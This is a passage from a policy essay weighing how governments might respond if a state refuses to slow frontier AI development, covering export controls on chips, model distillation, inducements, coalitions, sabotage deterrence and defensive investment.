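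Governments might also deliberately make false accusations, to learn a rival's secrets or to justify leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues would limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country and require both sides to approve the inspectors. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Friedman points out that the parties would still have to trust the standards of evidence and whoever settled disputes. More sensors would not solve that problem, because two governments could accept the same reading and disagree about what it proved.

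A good procedure cannot restrain an accuser that has already decided the other party is guilty. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stocks of banned chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The United States instead trusted its own intelligence, which was wrong, and invaded in March 2003. In a dispute over AI, the accuser might also fear that its rival would finish a banned model before the inspectors finished their work.

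## What can be done if a state refuses to slow down?

The penalties in a treaty apply only to states that have signed it, so other states have to decide how to respond if one refuses to join and builds the most powerful AI it can. They could slow down anyway, offer it incentives to join, trade on better terms with each other, refuse to sell the holdout chips, threaten to sabotage its AI projects, or race against it while building up their own defences. China is the usual example of a state that might refuse, though so far Trump has rejected a slowdown more openly than Xi.

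### Slowing down anyway

The country in front can slow down for a while and still be in front. Amodei relied on this in his plan of September 2026, which has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

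The evaluators would examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them, so outsiders could check whether it was keeping its promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for the same reason. Anthropic plans to give its evaluators desks, badges and laptops, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). For the second step, American companies might need waivers from competition law, which restricts deals between rivals.

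Only the third step needs China's agreement. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make AI safer. But he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with the passage where Amodei says this.

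Estimates of that lead range from almost nothing to about a year. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 says the gap has "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat American models in a coding test. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that the model performed well below the latest frontier models on hacking tasks.

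Most estimates based on many tests put the leading Chinese models four to nine months behind the American frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months for the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the testing centre that produced the US Commerce Department's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4, thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that independent measurements show a fairly steady gap.

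ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's average for the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months before release. It also cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that the lead would be about 13 months if Chinese companies couldn't copy American models. That estimate is based on leading American developers having about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

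### How many months would a lead buy?

Suppose China keeps advancing at its normal speed and the United States wants to stay at least three months ahead. With a seven-month lead, the United States can lose four months of it and still meet that goal. It could stop completely for four months, or work at half speed for eight, since at half speed it loses one month of its lead every two months.

| American lead | Delay it can afford | How long it could work at half speed | How long it could work at three-quarters speed |
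|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 13 months | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't delay dangerous models any further. Even with a 13-month lead, the United States could not delay them by the year or two that Amodei wants unless it gave up the whole lead.

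The American lead over China could be longer than published figures indicate. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these figures are usually backward-looking. A seven-month gap means that Chinese models match American models from seven months ago, but China could need more than seven months to reach today's American level if it is short of chips.

China might also slow down when the United States does. Chinese companies save time and money by staying just behind the leaders. They train on the output of American models, adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy specialised training data once it becomes cheaper. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead.

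Computing power gives another reason to think so. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead and each doubling adds the same amount, one doubling adds about three months. American companies could therefore move half their computing power from improving models to making them safe and eventually lose only about three months of their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar argument using older figures, which put the lead from a tenfold advantage at one to two years.

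Qian doubts that Washington would ever consider its lead large enough to let it slow down. People there told Qian that the United States should get further ahead first, but none could say clearly how far. They also worry about Chinese advantages that matter little over such a short period. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it doesn't have enough advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. Congress could avoid this problem by deciding in advance how many months of its lead the country should give up and whose tests to use.

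Another objection is that Amodei's company, Anthropic, would benefit from his plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei does want governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, which would make the plan less dependent on his judgement. But the limits in his second step would still partly be a deal between the leading companies.

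Companies could instead keep developing at full speed and release their models later. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares this to the drug industry, where companies develop new compounds freely but must test them before selling them. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would preserve the American lead and might widen it. But they wouldn't prevent accidents during training, such as the Australian Medicare intrusion.

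### Offering something in return

A government that refuses to slow down might change its mind if it is offered enough in return. In 2024 Amodei suggested that democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with a growing group of countries that supported them. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

A 1994 deal with North Korea suggests that payments can delay a state that refuses to slow down. The United States promised fuel oil and two civilian reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted eight years, with international inspectors on site, which would be a very long delay in AI. It ended after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb.

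Offering a state technology in exchange for restraint can help it build what the deal was meant to prevent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. AI chips pose the same problem, because a state could use chips delivered for medical research to train a frontier model.

China may not want the chips that Washington is willing to sell. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, but that Beijing has avoided these chips to develop its own industry. Beijing would probably be more interested in the best chips and the machines to make them, but the United States would lose much of its lead by selling them. Renting China access to chips located in other countries would be safer, since the supplier could end access if China broke the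 agreement.

A state might slow down in return for a security guarantee, but only if it believed the guarantee. The United States might promise never to use its lead in AI to attack or blackmail China. Chinese officials would know that Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and that Russia invaded it 20 years later. A guarantee might work better with the Gulf monarchies, which already depend on American protection.

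Any reward for slowing down gives other states a reason to refuse until they get one too. Providing the chips or money in instalments would limit the damage, because each instalment could depend on inspectors confirming that the state had kept its promises.

### Trading on better terms with members

A group of countries could slow down together and give each other easier access to chips and AI models than outsiders get. A state that refused would then miss out on the easier access, even if nobody punished it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade in this way to get countries to join.

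*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes a coalition of democracies. According to a summary by ypyl (2026), *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, the members would share chip supply chains, coordinate their policies on AI's risks and deny access to adversaries.

The United States tried something similar with the AI Diffusion Rule, which Joe Biden's administration issued in January 2025. The rule let about 18 close partners buy American chips almost freely, limited sales to most other countries, and blocked nearly all sales to China and other states under American arms embargoes. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally abolished it in November 2026, so there is no evidence of whether better access to chips would have changed any government's policy.

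It is difficult to keep a coalition's members to an export ban, because a country whose companies lose sales has a strong reason to overlook violations. During the Cold War, Western countries agreed not to sell the Soviet Union certain advanced technology. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold it machine tools anyway, which helped it make quieter submarines.

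Countries outside the coalition could also get AI technology from China. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and NDTV reports that Washington hurried to make a counteroffer. Anyone can download many of the best Chinese models for free. The coalition would therefore have to offer members something clearly better, such as the latest chips.

The other difficulty is that Amodei's coalition would be closed to China. If only democracies could join, China could not gain membership by slowing down, and would have no more reason to slow down than before. A coalition that admitted any state willing to accept inspections and limits would give China a reason to join, but members would have to sell advanced chips to a rival and rely on inspectors to make sure it didn't misuse them.

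### Refusing to sell chips

For years American export controls covered chips that companies shipped to China but not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China, Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's maximum speed by the length of the numbers it works with. This equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 750 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days but would need more than ten years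 for 10²⁶. The limit should therefore block rented frontier training but allow smaller projects.

Several other details affect how strict the rule will be:

- National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a company can't avoid it by spreading one job over several sites.
- Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.
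- Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't tell them, the government presumes that they know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

The rule lets officials approve applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, so its effect will depend on how many they approve. Washington could also use licences to bargain, by offering them to Chinese companies that accept inspections. Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department helped direct the writing of the rule, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China.

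### Have export controls slowed China?

Chinese developers are short of chips. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese companies came close to American models only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale copying. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that China could not keep up without American help. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) says that curbs on renting chips have reportedly delayed the Chinese company Zhipu and that China's lag could grow to nine months.

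Export controls may not be the only reason American companies have more chips than Chinese ones. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, which Business Today puts at more than 20 times China's disclosed figure. China's figure leaves out much of its state funding, but American companies would probably have more chips even if China could buy as many as it wanted. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.

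The controls have probably also strengthened China's own chip industry. Ahmed reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, and Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped in China was down to about a third in the first half of 2026. China was already trying to make its own chips and had set targets for this in 2015, but the controls gave its companies a reason to buy Chinese chips even though they were worse than Nvidia's.

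So far China's own chips haven't made up for the ones it can't buy. Chips from SMIC, its leading chipmaker, are more often faulty than TSMC's and perform worse, and SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. The AI Futures Project forecast that SMIC would still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Export controls have therefore probably slowed China for now, but they will probably also weaken American influence over it later. A China that made all its own chips would gain less from an agreement that offered foreign ones, and its chips would be harder to count.

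China can also retaliate. It supplies rare earths for American weapons and many components for American data centres, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that Washington therefore had to be careful. Export controls have not led to fighting, but each new one makes Beijing more suspicious of American talk about safety.

### Stopping the copying of models

American companies can also make their models harder to copy through distillation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that by April 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September, Anthropic linked five Chinese companies to more than 180 million messages over five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

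Training a model on another model's answers can improve it greatly. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that China's lag behind the United States in AI could almost double if China could not copy American models.

To make their models harder to copy, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%. The measures might cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue, and it expects people to find ways around them. In coding, for example, a model has to show the user which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can learn from those steps without seeing the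 reasoning.

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wants the US government to act as well, because each generation of models that Chinese developers copy gives them lasting gains. Congress is considering penalties, but the Trump administration has so far held off on sanctions. Penalties are unlikely to stop all copying, since grey-market sellers in China already resell access to Claude through other countries.

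If the United States blocks China from copying American AI, it may have less power to slow China by slowing itself. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who slows down when the boat does. Blocking copying would leave China further behind, which might give the United States more months to spend on safety, but it would also make China's progress depend less on how fast American companies worked.

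### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that if both sides could do this, neither would dare to try for dominance. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the theory that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

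In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend AI deterrence against its critics. They expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and want to make the resulting stand-off safer. Governments could tell each other in advance how they would respond to different actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to avoid mistakes.

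Mutual assured destruction works partly because everyone would know if a nuclear attack had happened. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no such clear red line. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual, so a government would have to choose a point at which to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests one possible point, the training of a model with advanced hacking ability.

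*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that rivals must be able to see when someone crosses the line, and must believe the other side is able and willing to respond.

It would be hard for a government to tell how close a rival is to building superintelligence. This matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that nuclear deterrence depends mainly on retaliation, whereas MAIM requires a government to act before its rival finishes, using whatever its spies can find out. Acting too late would make the threat useless, and acting on a mistaken report would mean attacking a country that was doing nothing unusual. AI projects would also need to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for a rival government to watch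 and disrupt.

Sabotage would probably also have to be repeated. If each attack delayed a project by six months and had a 5% chance of starting a war, a five-year delay would take ten attacks and carry about a 40% chance of war. These numbers are invented, but the risk would still grow with each attack if the numbers were different. An attack can also make a government more determined. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme.

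*Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence could lead to escalation, especially if some leaders never accepted the idea and treated sabotage as an ordinary act of war, but argues that an unrestricted race would also raise the risk of escalation. That is a fair argument against racing, but it doesn't show that sabotage is safer than the other options. Transparency between data centres would be useful under almost any agreement, and governments could adopt it without threatening anyone.

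### Racing on and building defences

A government could also assume that nobody will slow down, and prepare for the consequences. It would keep developing AI as fast as possible and use it to fix software flaws, detect new diseases and protect essential services. Trump and Sacks favour speed. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

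America's lead gives defenders a rough deadline for fixing their software. If Chinese companies match today's best American model in about six months and let anyone download the result, criminals could have similar abilities by then. American and British companies would have to fix the weaknesses that the American model found before the Chinese one came out. Large technology companies might manage this, but many hospitals and town councils run old software and have few staff to update it.

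Defences are less useful against a country's own AI. Better medical supplies would help after a terrorist attack, but they would not stop a company from losing control of a model it had built in a hurry. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI capable enough to decide the balance of power. Amodei replies in part that well-built AI could be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. His argument depends on the AI being well built, which is harder when developers are working at full speed.

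Governments can build defences without choosing to race. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, but recommend investing in resilience either way. They also want governments to develop verification technology now, so that an agreement remains possible if the danger becomes clearer.

### Comparing the options

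| Option | How soon it could work | Main cost | Risk of war | Effect on later talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down anyway | Weeks or months | Part of the lead | Low | Shows good faith, but leaves less of a lead to bargain with |
| Offer inducements | Months or years | Chips or money that may help a rival | Low | Good while both sides deliver |
| Trade on better terms with members | Years | Lost sales and disputes with outsiders | Low | Good if the refusing state can join |
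| Deny chips and block copying | Months for rented chips, longer for chip-making | Lost sales and retaliation | Low to moderate | Gives one side something to trade, but increases mistrust |
| Threaten sabotage | Unclear | Intelligence, protection and constant alert | High | Could force talks or end them |
| Race and build defences | Defences take months or years | More danger from one's own AI | Moderate | Poor, unless an accident changes minds |

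Amodei wants to slow down while denying China chips and copied models, because a longer lead would give the United States more time to spend on safety. In November he still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line" on export controls. Chinese state media have responded badly to this approach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to exclude China from AI governance.

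The controls would be more useful in negotiations if the United States said what China could do to have them relaxed. It could keep the rule on rented chips, for instance, but grant licences to companies that opened their training runs to inspectors. American companies could also slow down by the few months that their lead allows. The United States would lose some of its advantage, but it could reverse both steps if China gave nothing in return, whereas a failed attempt at sabotage would be much harder to undo.

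### If the United States refuses

Most of these options assume that the United States is trying to persuade China. If the United States refuses to slow down, other countries have far fewer options. Kumari warns that if the United States and China continue to dominate frontier AI, they could also shape how the rest of the world governs it.

Britain could slow down Google DeepMind's work in London, but Google could move that work to California. Britain has little to offer the United States that would be worth giving up a lead in AI. Threatening an ally with sabotage would be absurd, particularly one that supplies and maintains the missiles for Britain's nuclear submarines.

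The countries that supply American developers with chips and equipment could in theory stop selling to them. But most of these countries rely on American protection, and ASML's most advanced machines need a light source that the company makes in San Diego. An embargo would quickly hurt the supplying countries and might push chip production to the United States.

Britain and other middle powers could more realistically set joint testing rules for their markets, although Trump might respond with tariffs. Britain could also cooperate with California, which has its own AI safety law and several of the leading developers.

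Britain can strengthen its defences without anyone's permission. It could use the AI Security Institute's early access to new models to warn hospitals, banks and power companies about the attacks those models make possible. It could also pay for the meters and secure chips needed to verify a future treaty. Neither measure would slow American companies down, but having working verification equipment would let the United States and China put an agreement into effect sooner if a later US president wanted one.
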